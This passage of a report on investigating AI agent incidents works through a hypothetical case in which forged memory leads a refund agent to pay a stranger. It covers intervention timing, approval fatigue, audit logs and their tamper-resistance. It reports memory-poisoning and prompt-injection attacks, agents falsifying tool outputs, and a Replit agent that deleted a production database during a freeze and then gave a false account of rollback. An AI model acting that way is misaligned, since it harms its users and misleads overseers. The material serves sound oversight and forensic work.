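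MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* lists such a search as a trap. Another is "root cause seduction", the assumption that an accident has one root cause. This assumption gives investigators an illusion of control while they fix symptoms and the same accident recurs. Dekker's *The Field Guide* goes further and holds that there are no root causes, only multiple factors, "each necessary and only jointly sufficient". That is a useful corrective but too strict as a definition, because neither forgery was necessary in the variant of the refund case with two forgeries.

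### When to stop looking back

Every decision has earlier decisions behind it. The finance systems owner followed a procedure, somebody wrote that procedure, somebody hired the writer, and somebody founded the retailer. An investigator could stop at whichever person was easiest to blame, which is a serious objection to tracing decisions at all. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* discusses the subjectivity of selecting events and conditions for a causal chain. But stopping too early is also a problem. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), guidance from a European safety and reliability association, lists analyses that stop at direct causes among the symptoms of failure to learn.

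A workable rule is to stop at decisions that someone had the power and information to make differently, and that changed the likelihood or size of the harm. The investigator applies it to each setting separately:

- If the decision didn't change the likelihood or size of the harm, drop it.
- If the person lacked the power to decide otherwise, look for whoever had it.
- If the person lacked the information, look for whoever controlled it. If nobody had it, end the search there.
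- If the decision meets all the conditions, record it and stop.

"Information" has to include whatever the job's normal checks would have revealed, since otherwise the rule would favour people who avoided them. The table shows the rule applied to six decisions.

| Decision | Changed the harm? | Power? | Information? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the credential unlimited | Yes, a €1,000 daily limit would have cut the loss to €960 | Yes | Yes, past refund totals | Stop |
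| Suspend part of the approval rule | Yes, the full rule would have cut the loss to €480 | Yes | Yes, the record mentions splitting | Stop |
| Leave it suspended after the sale | Yes, for the same reason | Yes | Yes, the expiry date | Stop |
| Let the agent save facts from any email | Yes, wrong payments fell from 60 to 2 in 100 without the note | Yes | Unclear, the record mentions only privacy | Find out what warnings the engineer had |
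| Always use the newest model | Unknown if the earlier version is gone | Yes | Yes, if the provider says the name can move | Undetermined |
| Found the retailer | Yes, no retailer would have meant no loss | Yes | No | End the search |

The information condition is the main reason the rule excludes remote decisions. The founder could have acted differently, and the loss could not have happened without the company, but nothing known at the time pointed to forged notes in an agent's memory. The rule doesn't settle every case. If the platform engineer had never received a warning about memory attacks, investigators would look instead for whoever was supposed to pass on such warnings, and they could reasonably disagree about who that was.

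It also needs care when someone has power in name only. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, define a responsibility vacuum as a decision for which nobody has both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it:

Vacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) ∧ ∀E: ¬(Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D))

Here D is a decision and E is any person or other entity. Capacity depends on time, attention and access to the underlying material. Suppose the risk reviewer receives 60 proposed changes a day and can properly examine only 15. The reviewer's signature looks the same on all 60, so the records can't show which ones the reviewer properly examined. Under the stopping rule, the search then moves to the person who set that workload.

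Romanchuk and Bondar recommend making someone responsible for whole batches or systems instead of individual decisions. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure the point at which review becomes a formality. An investigator would need evidence of the reviewer's workload before excusing them.

### Judging a decision after the loss

Another objection is that hindsight makes every decision look negligent. Once the retailer knows about the ten payments, the words "a refund could be split" in the change record look like an ignored warning, but the same words may appear in the records of dozens of other approved changes that did no harm.

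The change record offers some protection because it shows what people knew before the loss, provided nobody has altered it. Azarang judges a change by whether the evidence available at the time justified it. Similarly, Cobbe and colleagues explain that courts applying administrative law generally review whether the process was correct, not whether the outcome was right. The retailer could also mix this change record with others and give them to a reviewer who doesn't know which one preceded a loss. That reviewer might well accept a two-week suspension during a sale, but leaving it in place for four months would be hard to defend even to someone who didn't know about the stranger.

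The protection is incomplete. As Farrag and Saber note, an approval records that someone acted, but not what that person understood. People who expect an investigation may also list every risk they can think of, and such a list is poor evidence of what they weighed. Asking for the two or three risks that nearly stopped the change would make the record more informative.

Suspending part of the approval rule meets all the conditions of the stopping rule, because the risk reviewer could have refused and the loss would then have been €480. Meeting those conditions doesn't establish negligence, since the suspension may have been reasonable with a queue of customers waiting for their money. Either way, the retailer has good reason to change how it grants such exceptions.

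## Who could have interrupted the action

The settings that exposed the retailer to this loss were in place before its refund agent began paying the stranger, but the payments took eighteen minutes. An intervention point is a moment when an identified person or control could have stopped or limited an action. Minute 11, when the duty supervisor opened the alert, looks like one. To confirm this, an investigator has to show that the supervisor met five conditions.

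| Condition | What it requires of the supervisor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The alert had reached them | Delivery and opening times in the alert log |
| Understanding | They could tell from it that something was wrong | A copy of the alert as it looked on screen, and training records |
| Authority | The rules let them stop the agent without asking anyone | Duty rules written before the loss |
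| Means | A stop control existed, their login could use it, and it worked | Access settings on the day, and a test of the control |
| Time | A stop could take effect before more money left | Log times, and timings from drills |

If any one condition fails, the supervisor could not have interrupted the payments, and the repair depends on which condition failed. Suppose the alert read "Refund agent: unusual activity". The supervisor would have known that something had happened, but not that the account belonged to a stranger, so the retailer should rewrite the alert. If the alert was clear but only the finance team could freeze payments, the retailer should change the duty rules instead.

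As with the stopping rule for earlier decisions, a supervisor who muted the alerts can't plead a lack of information.

The same conditions apply to other candidates. The payment provider had the means to refuse a transfer but lacked the information, because nothing it received connected the account number to a customer. An automatic control must meet equivalent conditions. A rule that pauses suspicious payments needs data on past payments, a test for identifying the problem, permission to block the agent, and enough speed to act in time.

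### How much time there was

The time condition is an inequality:

T(detect) + T(decide) + T(stop) < T(harm)

Detection time runs from the first harmful step until the person has the information. Decision time runs from then until they choose to stop the agent, and stopping time runs from that choice until the stop takes effect. The person could have prevented the harm only if these three times add up to less than the time between the first harmful step and the harm.

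The retailer lost its money in ten payments, and the deadlines for stopping them ran from minute 0 to minute 18. A stop prevents every payment that would have left after it takes effect.

| Who or what stops the agent | Detect | Decide | Stop | Takes effect | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, as soon as the alert fires | 7 min | 0 | 0 | Minute 7 | 6 payments, €2,880 |
| The supervisor, on opening the alert | 11 min | 0 | 0 | Minute 11 | 4 payments, €1,920 |
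| A supervisor who needs four minutes to find the control | 11 min | 0 | 4 min | Minute 15 | 2 payments, €960 |
| A supervisor who also spends three minutes checking the account | 11 min | 3 min | 4 min | Minute 18 | Nothing |

In the last row, the supervisor does everything right and the final payment leaves just as the stop takes effect.

The table also shows that four payments, worth €1,920, went out before the alert fired, so a supervisor relying on the alert could not have stopped them. Whoever chose the alert's trigger had more influence over those payments. Another €960 went out after the alert fired but before the supervisor opened it. The supervisor may be responsible for that delay, depending on what the retailer expected. If the retailer's rules allowed five minutes to open an alert, the supervisor was on time, and the fault would lie in setting a five-minute target for an agent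 that can pay every two minutes.

The design of the alert determines whether a supervisor can save the last €1,920. While the supervisor searches for the stop control, €960 is paid out, and another €960 is paid out while they check the account. If the alert had included a stop button and shown that the account differed from the one on the customer's file, a supervisor who opened it at minute 11 could have stopped all four remaining payments.

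An automatic pause would have worked even better, and it wouldn't have needed anyone to be watching. The usual objection is that false alarms would interrupt legitimate work. That objection is weak for refunds, because a customer loses very little by waiting another fifteen minutes. It is stronger for an agent halfway through moving a database, where an abrupt stop can do damage.

### Before, during and after an action

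Organisations have four main ways to intervene. They can require approval before an action, supervise the agent during it, set automatic limits, or reverse the action afterwards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, combines the first three. Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email (OpenAI calls this "watch mode"), and declines some high-risk tasks.

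Each method should leave its own evidence.

| Method | In the refund case | What the record should hold |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A person accepts or refuses a payment | The exact payment, the approver, the time, the answer, and the screen the approver saw |
| Supervision | The duty supervisor watches for alerts | Who was on duty, what they opened and when, which controls they could use, and any attempt to stop the agent |
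| Automatic limit | Software blocks payments above a daily total | The limit in force, and every check with its result, including passes |
| Reversal | The retailer asks for the money back | The time of the request, the last moment at which reversal was possible, and the amount recovered |

Approval has to come before the action takes effect. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a checkpoint after a payment "records consent too late", and recommend a prompt that shows the exact effect and the remaining alternatives. The Singapore Consensus describes a "return of control" option in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, which also lets a person change the details of an action before it runs. If they do, the record needs both the agent's version and the edited one. Otherwise an investigator can't tell, for example, whether the agent or the approver chose the account that received a payment.

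Reversing an action can make up for stopping it late. If the payment provider could cancel any transfer within ten minutes, the supervisor could, at minute 11, stop the last four payments and cancel the five made between minutes 2 and 10. The retailer would lose only the first €480. Not every action can be reversed. Shi and DiFranzo distinguish effects that someone can undo, such as a mistaken change to a shopping cart, from those that may need compensation, such as a nonrefundable ticket. They recommend stronger checks beforehand when the effects can't be repaired.

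### What an approval is worth

After the loss, the retailer might require a person to approve every refund, however small. Whether that person would have noticed the stranger's account depends partly on what the approval screen would have shown.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies this using cases much like the refund. In one, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Malicious text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so the request alone doesn't reveal the problem.

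The researchers gave 80 volunteers twelve requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens.

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's restrictions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
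| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect may also have reduced unsafe approvals. The adjusted estimate is a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The statement made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. In those cases, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two screens. Real approvers may do worse than these volunteers, because half of the requests in the study were unsafe, while a retailer's approver might see one forged refund a year.

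These results are a good reason to keep a copy of the approval screen. If an approver accepted a €480 payment after seeing only an amount and an account number, the approval is weak evidence that they knew where the money was going. It would be much stronger evidence if the screen had shown that the account came from an email and that the customer had never used it.

Attackers can also exploit the approval screen. The Singapore Consensus cites Google DeepMind work on possible attacks designed to tire approvers or show them harmless-looking summaries. An investigator who finds such an attack should not treat the approval as informed.

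Many users never read the approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that inadequate user review contributed to the damage in 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of the 105, users had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

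Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop examining requests after seeing too many of them. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This figure alone is weak evidence of approval fatigue, since most commands are harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, perhaps because they read plans more carefully, or simply because plans more often need changing.

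In a more informative controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Requiring human approval as well would have caught only 6 of the 116 it missed.

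Anthropic published these results to support making the automatic check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them careless. That doesn't easily explain the decline during a session, because the stakes stayed the same throughout. However, paid testers may get bored sooner than engineers would. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

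*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that, because reviewers tire, sending them more actions can make the outcome less safe. Anthropic's rates allow a rough illustration. Suppose an agent attempts five dangerous actions a day. One filter sends a reviewer 20 prompts that include four of them, and another sends 500 prompts that include all five, evenly spread. If the reviewer catches 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, they will catch an average of 0.68 a day with the first filter and 0.31 with the second. Neither filter gives much protection, and requiring a person to approve every refund would move the retailer towards the second.

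### What supervisors notice

Someone who supervises an agent without approving each step has to notice trouble unprompted. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that people work this way more often as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (periods from when Claude starts working until it stops) that users interrupt rises from 5% to around 9%.

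Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the data don't show that users interrupt at the right moments. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and in another 17% of cases they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The median turn lasts only about 45 seconds, so a user who looks away for a minute will often return to finished work.

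The same study estimates that 73% of tool calls through Anthropic's public interface for developers have a human in the loop in some way, and that 0.8% are irreversible. Claude classified the calls from limited context. A "human in the loop" could be anyone from an attentive expert to a person who approves everything, so the 73% figure doesn't show how many of these people met the five conditions.

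For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks and a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect but passed the checks provided. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

An overseer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that they checked properly. Time spent was a better indicator, since participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Skill in Python also helped. Beginners fixed 16.7% of hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57.1%, though these groups had only six and seven members. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so a retailer choosing a supervisor may do better to prioritize knowledge of refunds over knowledge of agents.

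A visible failure made participants more alert, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came right after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group included only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Participants reviewed finished code, and live supervision may differ. But the retailer's supervisor also had no visible failure as a warning, because every payment to the stranger went through normally.

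*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of automation erodes the skills that oversight needs. It draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation" from 1983: the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. It also cites automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when the suggestion is wrong. Among other remedies, it proposes that developers add deliberate pauses and clearer interfaces, and that deployers rotate staff and train them to recognize the signs of fatigue.

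Anthropic's rising interruption rate is mild evidence against a general decline in attention, but it doesn't measure skill. A supervisor at the retailer who has never had to stop the agent may well need four minutes to find the control, and a short drill would reveal this before the delay causes a loss.

Shi and DiFranzo describe a "reduced-supervision paradox", in which an agent is useful because nobody has to watch each step, but accountability then depends more on the permissions, records, stops and repairs around it. They examined 63 public papers and documents about agents and found clear descriptions of traces in 37, of checkpoint placement in 6, and of a way to recover from a wrong action in 2. One person did most of the coding, and the systems may have controls that the documents don't describe.

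They conclude that detailed traces can become a substitute for accountability, because users are left to find errors after it is too late to intervene. With a perfect trace, the retailer could reconstruct all ten payments but might still have had no way to stop the last four.

### Oversight duties and standards

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this work must be able to:

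- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor its operation
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it may present a risk as the Act defines it, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. These rules have been postponed, and the refund agent probably falls outside them, so for the retailer they are a useful checklist rather than a legal duty.

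Together, the articles cover information, understanding, authority and means, but none specifically addresses time. The Act requires oversight to be "effective". A stop after the last payment is hardly effective, but the Act gives no way to calculate how quickly a stop must work.

The timing calculation does not cover the "safe state" requirement. If the supervisor halts the refund agent after the provider has sent a payment but before the agent has recorded it, the agent may make the same payment again when it restarts. An investigator should therefore check both when a stop took effect and what happened afterwards.

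ISO/IEC's international standard *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) comes closer to addressing time. It says control should ideally pass to whoever intervenes "within reasonable time, space, energy and complexity limits". The controller may be a human or another external agent. The standard also covers the cost of transferring control, uncertainty during the transfer, and tests of whether control works. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that people often can't observe or interpret critical changes inside an AI system in real time, which is a good reason to let software stop the system first.

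A companion document, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), extends this work to human control and monitoring. Its draft went to a twelve-week ballot in November 2025. Europe is preparing its own standard. BSI, the British standards body, published a draft, *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 30 July. BSI says it contains requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service.

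### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how a person working beside an automated system can take the blame for an accident even though they barely controlled the system. Blaming that person protects the system and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

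The duty supervisor was an obvious person to interrupt the action, but even an instant response to the alert would have left €1,920 unrecovered. With a vague alert and a stop control hidden on another screen, the supervisor might have saved nothing. A hurried inquiry could still easily conclude that the supervisor responded too slowly, because the alert log lists the supervisor's name next to a four-minute delay but doesn't name whoever put the control on another screen. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that oversight of agents in general falls almost entirely on users, who rarely have the tools for it.

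One reply is that organisations still need named overseers. If an alert goes to a shared inbox, everyone can assume that someone else will open it. Automatic controls also fail sometimes. Anthropic's check missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and somebody needs the authority to stop an agent that does something no rule covers. Article 26 likewise requires deployers to assign oversight to particular people.

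The reply correctly justifies giving someone the job of stopping the agent, but it doesn't justify blaming that person whenever the job goes wrong. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight and assume it is enough. A chart can show who had the job, but not whether that person had a clear alert, a working control or enough time.

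The five conditions could also be misused to excuse everyone. A supervisor who ignored a plain warning might claim not to have understood it, so each condition needs evidence from before or during the run, such as the alert's exact wording and the results of the last drill. If a condition was not met, investigators should next examine whoever controlled it, such as the alert's designer.

Suppose the alert showed the wrong account, the stop button was beside the alert, and the supervisor had used the button in a drill the week before. The supervisor would then have to answer for the four payments that left after minute 11, worth €1,920. They would have to answer for the two payments before that, worth €960, only if they should have opened the alert sooner.

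## What must be recorded, and when the record can be trusted

Every finding about the refund case, from the origin of the saved note to the minute the supervisor opened the alert, depends on a record. The retailer can rely on that record only if its software captured the right facts at the time and nobody has changed them since.

*Auditable Agents* separates three terms that people often confuse. Accountability means that someone can determine whether a system followed the rules and who was responsible if it didn't. Auditability means that the system leaves enough trustworthy evidence to determine this. Auditing means examining that evidence. The paper argues that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable, and it divides auditability into five conditions.

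| Condition | What an auditor can establish | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | What happened | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of the necessary details that survive for each |
| Coverage of the whole run | The context in which it happened | Share of the run's phases in the record; total length of the missing phases |
| Checkable policy | Whether the action broke a rule | Share of rules that the record can decide; time from a violation until the record reveals it |
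| Attributable responsibility | Who or what was behind the action | Share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started them; average length of the chain recovered |
| Intact evidence | Whether anyone has altered the record | Level of protection, from none to signed; time needed to verify it |

The two measures for actions, coverage and detail, can give very different results. Suppose an investigator needs four details of each payment: the amount, the account, the customer and the result. If the retailer's log lists all ten payments but leaves out the customer, it scores 100% for coverage and 75% for detail. A log containing only "payment tool called" for each payment would also score 100% for coverage, but nobody could reconstruct a payment from it.

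A phase is a stretch of a run, such as planning, waiting for approval or retrying. In the paper's example, a company's agent queries customer records and then sends an email. Before sending it, the agent may have tried to send a different email, been blocked by a policy check, changed the text and obtained a person's approval. If the log contains only the query and the email, without those phases, an auditor can't distinguish a clean run from a retry that got around a rule.

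The measures for phases don't account for the importance of what the log omits. Suppose the payment run has four phases (reading the request, reading memory, paying and reporting back) and the log omits the second. The log would score 75%, with a gap of perhaps one step, even though the stranger's account number entered the run in that step. The measures also apply to one run at a time, so a perfect score for the payment run would not measure how well the log covered the run that saved the note three weeks earlier.

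If a phase is missing from the record, it may never have happened, or the software may have failed to record it. *Auditable Agents* suggests that markers at the start and end of each phase may be needed to tell these cases apart, but treats the problem as open. It also leaves each organisation to set its own minimum scores and offers no evidence on what those should be.

### How one missing field hides a violation

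The policy condition covers structural rules, which software can check mechanically, such as "this tool needs prior approval". An auditor who checks such a rule against a record can find that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the record is insufficient to decide. The paper writes the last result as ⊥ (undecidable).

Its central proposition is about undecidable rules. Let π be a rule, L the record, and F the set of fields needed to decide the rule. If even one field in F is missing from every recorded step that could help to decide π, then

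π(L) = ⊥

This condition doesn't include the number of recorded events. For example, suppose the retailer has three written rules and its log leaves out the customer.

| Rule | Fields needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A payment above €500 needs approval | Amount, approval | Complied |
| A refund goes only to the account on the customer's file | Account, customer | Undecidable |
| No customer receives more than they are owed | Amount, customer | Undecidable |

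The ten payments broke the second rule, but the auditor can't tell that from this log, and logging more payments with the same fields would not help. The auditor can check only the rule that the agent obeyed, so "No violations found" would be accurate but misleading. An audit report should separately count the rules that can't be decided from the log.

*Auditable Agents* calls the proposition "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from the definition of a required field. The proposition also sets only a minimum. If the log identified the customer for nine payments but not the tenth, the proposition would not apply, even though nobody could check the tenth payment.

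The result also covers only the record, and an investigator can sometimes fill a gap from other sources. If the log had the customer's number but not the account on file, the retailer could look up the account in its customer database, provided nobody had changed it since. It could not do this without the customer's number. The most damaging fields to leave out are therefore those that link records, such as a customer number or a run identifier.

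Many important rules are not structural, so the proposition doesn't cover them. The paper's example is the rule that an agent should not disclose information that could identify a customer. Deciding whether a message does so takes judgement.

### How practical such records are

The paper supports its position with three sets of evidence, all from tools that its own researchers built.

Agent Audit examines an agent's source code without running it. In six open-source projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, it reported 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The researchers infer that projects with such basic weaknesses are unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

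That inference is plausible but indirect, because the scan looked for security flaws and did not check whether the projects' logs were adequate. The count may also be too high. Only 134 findings were in the highest confidence tier. When the researchers ran a later version of the tool on OpenClaw, the open-source personal assistant, automatic triage dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw trusts its plugins by design.

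The second tool, Aegis, is a checkpoint between the model's request and the tool that would carry it out. It scans the details of each call, applies the organisation's rules, and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person. It also writes a signed record of the call and the decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. At the median, a run with 300 calls would lose about two and a half seconds, whereas a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds for a single response. This is good evidence that the delay is no reason to go without a protected log.

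Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. These results are less informative because the researchers selected the attacks themselves. Aegis's records identify the immediate executor and the session, but not the full chain of delegation.

The third set of evidence is about missing logs. Implicit execution tracing uses secret keys to give each agent's choice of words a faint statistical pattern. Someone with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote each part of a text, even if the names and logs are gone. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed between 82% and 87% of tokens (the small units of text that models process) to the right agent.

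In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, the method reached 21.5% to 24.5% at the level of agents, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods. This is an improvement, but still far too low for deciding who was responsible. The method also has to be in place before the incident, and it identifies who wrote a text but not which payments an agent made.

If a field was not captured and left no trace elsewhere, later analysis cannot restore it. *Auditable Agents* therefore puts most weight on checks during a run, because only then can software both observe an action and create protected evidence of it. The researchers have not yet fully audited a deployed system under all five conditions, so their evidence shows only that the individual parts are feasible.

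### What an investigator can recover from OpenClaw

Gruber and Hilgert's forensic study of OpenClaw gives a better idea of what a real agent leaves behind when nobody has prepared for an investigation.

Many records survive, and the session transcripts are the most informative. They contain the user's messages and pair every tool call with its result through a shared identifier. When the agent edits one of its own memory files, the transcript includes the text it wrote, so an investigator can often rebuild an earlier version of a note. Deleting a session only renames its transcript. A subagent's transcript often remains on disk after OpenClaw has removed its entry from the index. Dated backups of the configuration show roughly which settings applied at a given time.

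The most serious gap is the model's input, because OpenClaw does not keep the prompt it assembles. It may store a summary of which memory files it inserted, but the summary doesn't persist reliably and may reflect only the latest state. An investigator therefore has to rebuild the input from parts that may have changed since. Transcripts cover only the agent's own changes to memory files, so they miss edits that a person made directly.

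If the retailer's refund agent ran on OpenClaw, the transcripts would probably contain the call that saved the note and all ten payment requests. If the agent searched its memory before paying, the transcripts would also contain the search result. But if OpenClaw had loaded the note automatically, the investigator would have to infer that the note was in the prompt when the model chose the account. The replays would also be less reliable, because they are supposed to start from the same prompt.

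OpenClaw also keeps separate runtime logs, but a cleanup routine deletes log files older than 24 hours whenever the logging software starts or its settings change. The logs list tool calls, so a call that appears in them but not in the transcript suggests that someone has tampered with the transcript. Many engineers would instinctively restart the agent after an incident, which can destroy this evidence, so an investigator should copy the logs first.

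The transcripts contain only the part of the model's reasoning that the provider returns. Gruber and Hilgert note that providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini return summaries instead of the full text. They found the summaries from one Gemini model informative, but even a full reasoning trace may omit the cause of an action.

An investigator must also interpret missing files carefully. When Gruber and Hilgert asked for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a text file that it reads periodically. Finding no scheduled job therefore doesn't prove that nobody asked for a reminder. Configuration files and folder layouts were consistent from run to run, so their absence is more informative.

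The study covered one version of OpenClaw, a fast-changing program, on one operating system, and it excluded network traffic and the computer's working memory. Commercial agents may keep more or fewer records than OpenClaw does.

### Four levels of protection

A complete record is of little use if the person under investigation could have edited it. *Auditable Agents* ranks records by how well they resist such editing.

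| Level | Protection | What it fails to prove |
|---|---|---|
| 0: None | No means of detecting a change | That any entry is original |
| 1: Append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries | That the contents of each entry are original |
| 2: Hash-chained | A change to one entry breaks the links after it | That nobody rebuilt the chain after making a change |
| 3: Signed | An outsider can verify the record without relying on the system that produced it | That the entries were true, or that every event has an entry |

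A hash is another name for a digest, the short string that changes whenever the content does. In a hash chain, the software computes each hash from the new entry and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here rᵢ is the entry, hᵢ is its hash and H is the function that computes it. Suppose someone changes the third payment in the retailer's log from €480 to €48. The third hash no longer matches, and correcting it means recomputing every later hash, up to the tenth. But a person who controls the whole file can quickly recompute all eight. They could also cut off the last three entries, and the remaining seven would still form a valid chain. To detect either change, the retailer needs a copy of the latest hash somewhere this person can't reach.

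A digital signature solves part of this problem. The system signs entries with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. Someone without the private key can't produce a valid signature for an altered entry. The protection depends on who can use that key. If the retailer's agent can use it, an attacker who takes control of the agent may be able to sign false entries.

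Such interference is a realistic concern. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may manipulate logs to conceal malicious activity. Greenblatt reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, found falsified tool outputs in over 7% of about 1,300 transcripts from a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents. All of these falsified outputs were easy-to-notice tests. It is safest for software outside the agent's control to record each tool call and result directly and to hold the signing key.

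Even then, a signature shows that a record is unchanged, not that it was true when written. For example, the retailer's agent saved the stranger's account number as the customer's. A signed copy of that note would prove that the agent saved it, but the note would still be false. Signing also can't cover events that the software never recorded.

The time of signing also matters. If the retailer signed its log the morning after the loss, the signature would protect the log from then on but couldn't rule out changes made during the night. The log should record when each signature was made, so that readers don't assume a late signature protected it from the start.

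Strong protection seems to be rare. Among the existing approaches that *Auditable Agents* compares, only two give records any cryptographic protection or make tampering evident. OpenClaw's transcripts are plain files in the user's home directory, which apparently puts them at level 0. An investigator can still check them against backups and logs on other machines, but this takes longer and may be inconclusive.

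### The agent's own account

An agent's own account of what it did is weak evidence, even though asking the agent is the quickest way to find out. A case from July 2025 shows why. Fortune (2025) reported that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the software company Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The project was under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any changes.

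When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run unauthorised commands, panicked in response to empty queries and ignored an instruction to wait for human approval. It called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". It also told Lemkin that rolling the database back to an earlier version wouldn't work, but the rollback worked. According to a post by Lemkin quoted in an article on the AI Incident Database, the agent had said a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version.

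This account mixed true, false and unsupported claims. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. The claim about the rollback was false, and anyone who believed it would have given up on recoverable data. There is no good evidence for the panic. When a model explains an earlier action, it generates new text from the conversation so far, including the user's questions. It doesn't retrieve a stored record of why it acted. All three claims came in the same confident tone, so Lemkin couldn't have told which were true just by reading them.

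The confession also drew attention away from the operating conditions. An investigator who accepted "a catastrophic failure on my part" would have concluded that the agent was at fault and perhaps stopped there. Masad wrote that an agent in development had deleted data from the production database, which "should never be possible". Replit then introduced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases beforehand would have protected the production data whichever model the agent used, while changing the model only might have.

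An agent's account can still be a useful lead, because it may point to a command or file among thousands of log entries, which the investigator can then check. Lemkin told Fortune that, with hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's claim about the database. A model's reasoning before an action is usually better evidence than its explanation afterwards. In the poisoned-memory experiments by Ahad and colleagues, for example, the earlier reasoning usually cited the false document.

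The retailer can test some explanations by replay. Suppose its agent is asked about the instalments and says it split the refund to avoid waiting for approval. The investigator can raise the approval threshold to €5,000 and run the task again many times. If the agent still pays in instalments just as often, the explanation is probably wrong. If it starts paying in one sum, the threshold affected its behaviour, and the investigator can record that result instead of the agent's statement.

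### How long to keep records, and who may see them

The AI Act's record-keeping rule (European Commission, *Article 12*) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by providers and deployers. The Digital Omnibus postponed this requirement, among others.

The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the times of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act does not require any specific fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. An agent's log could therefore satisfy the general wording and still leave out the customer's number.

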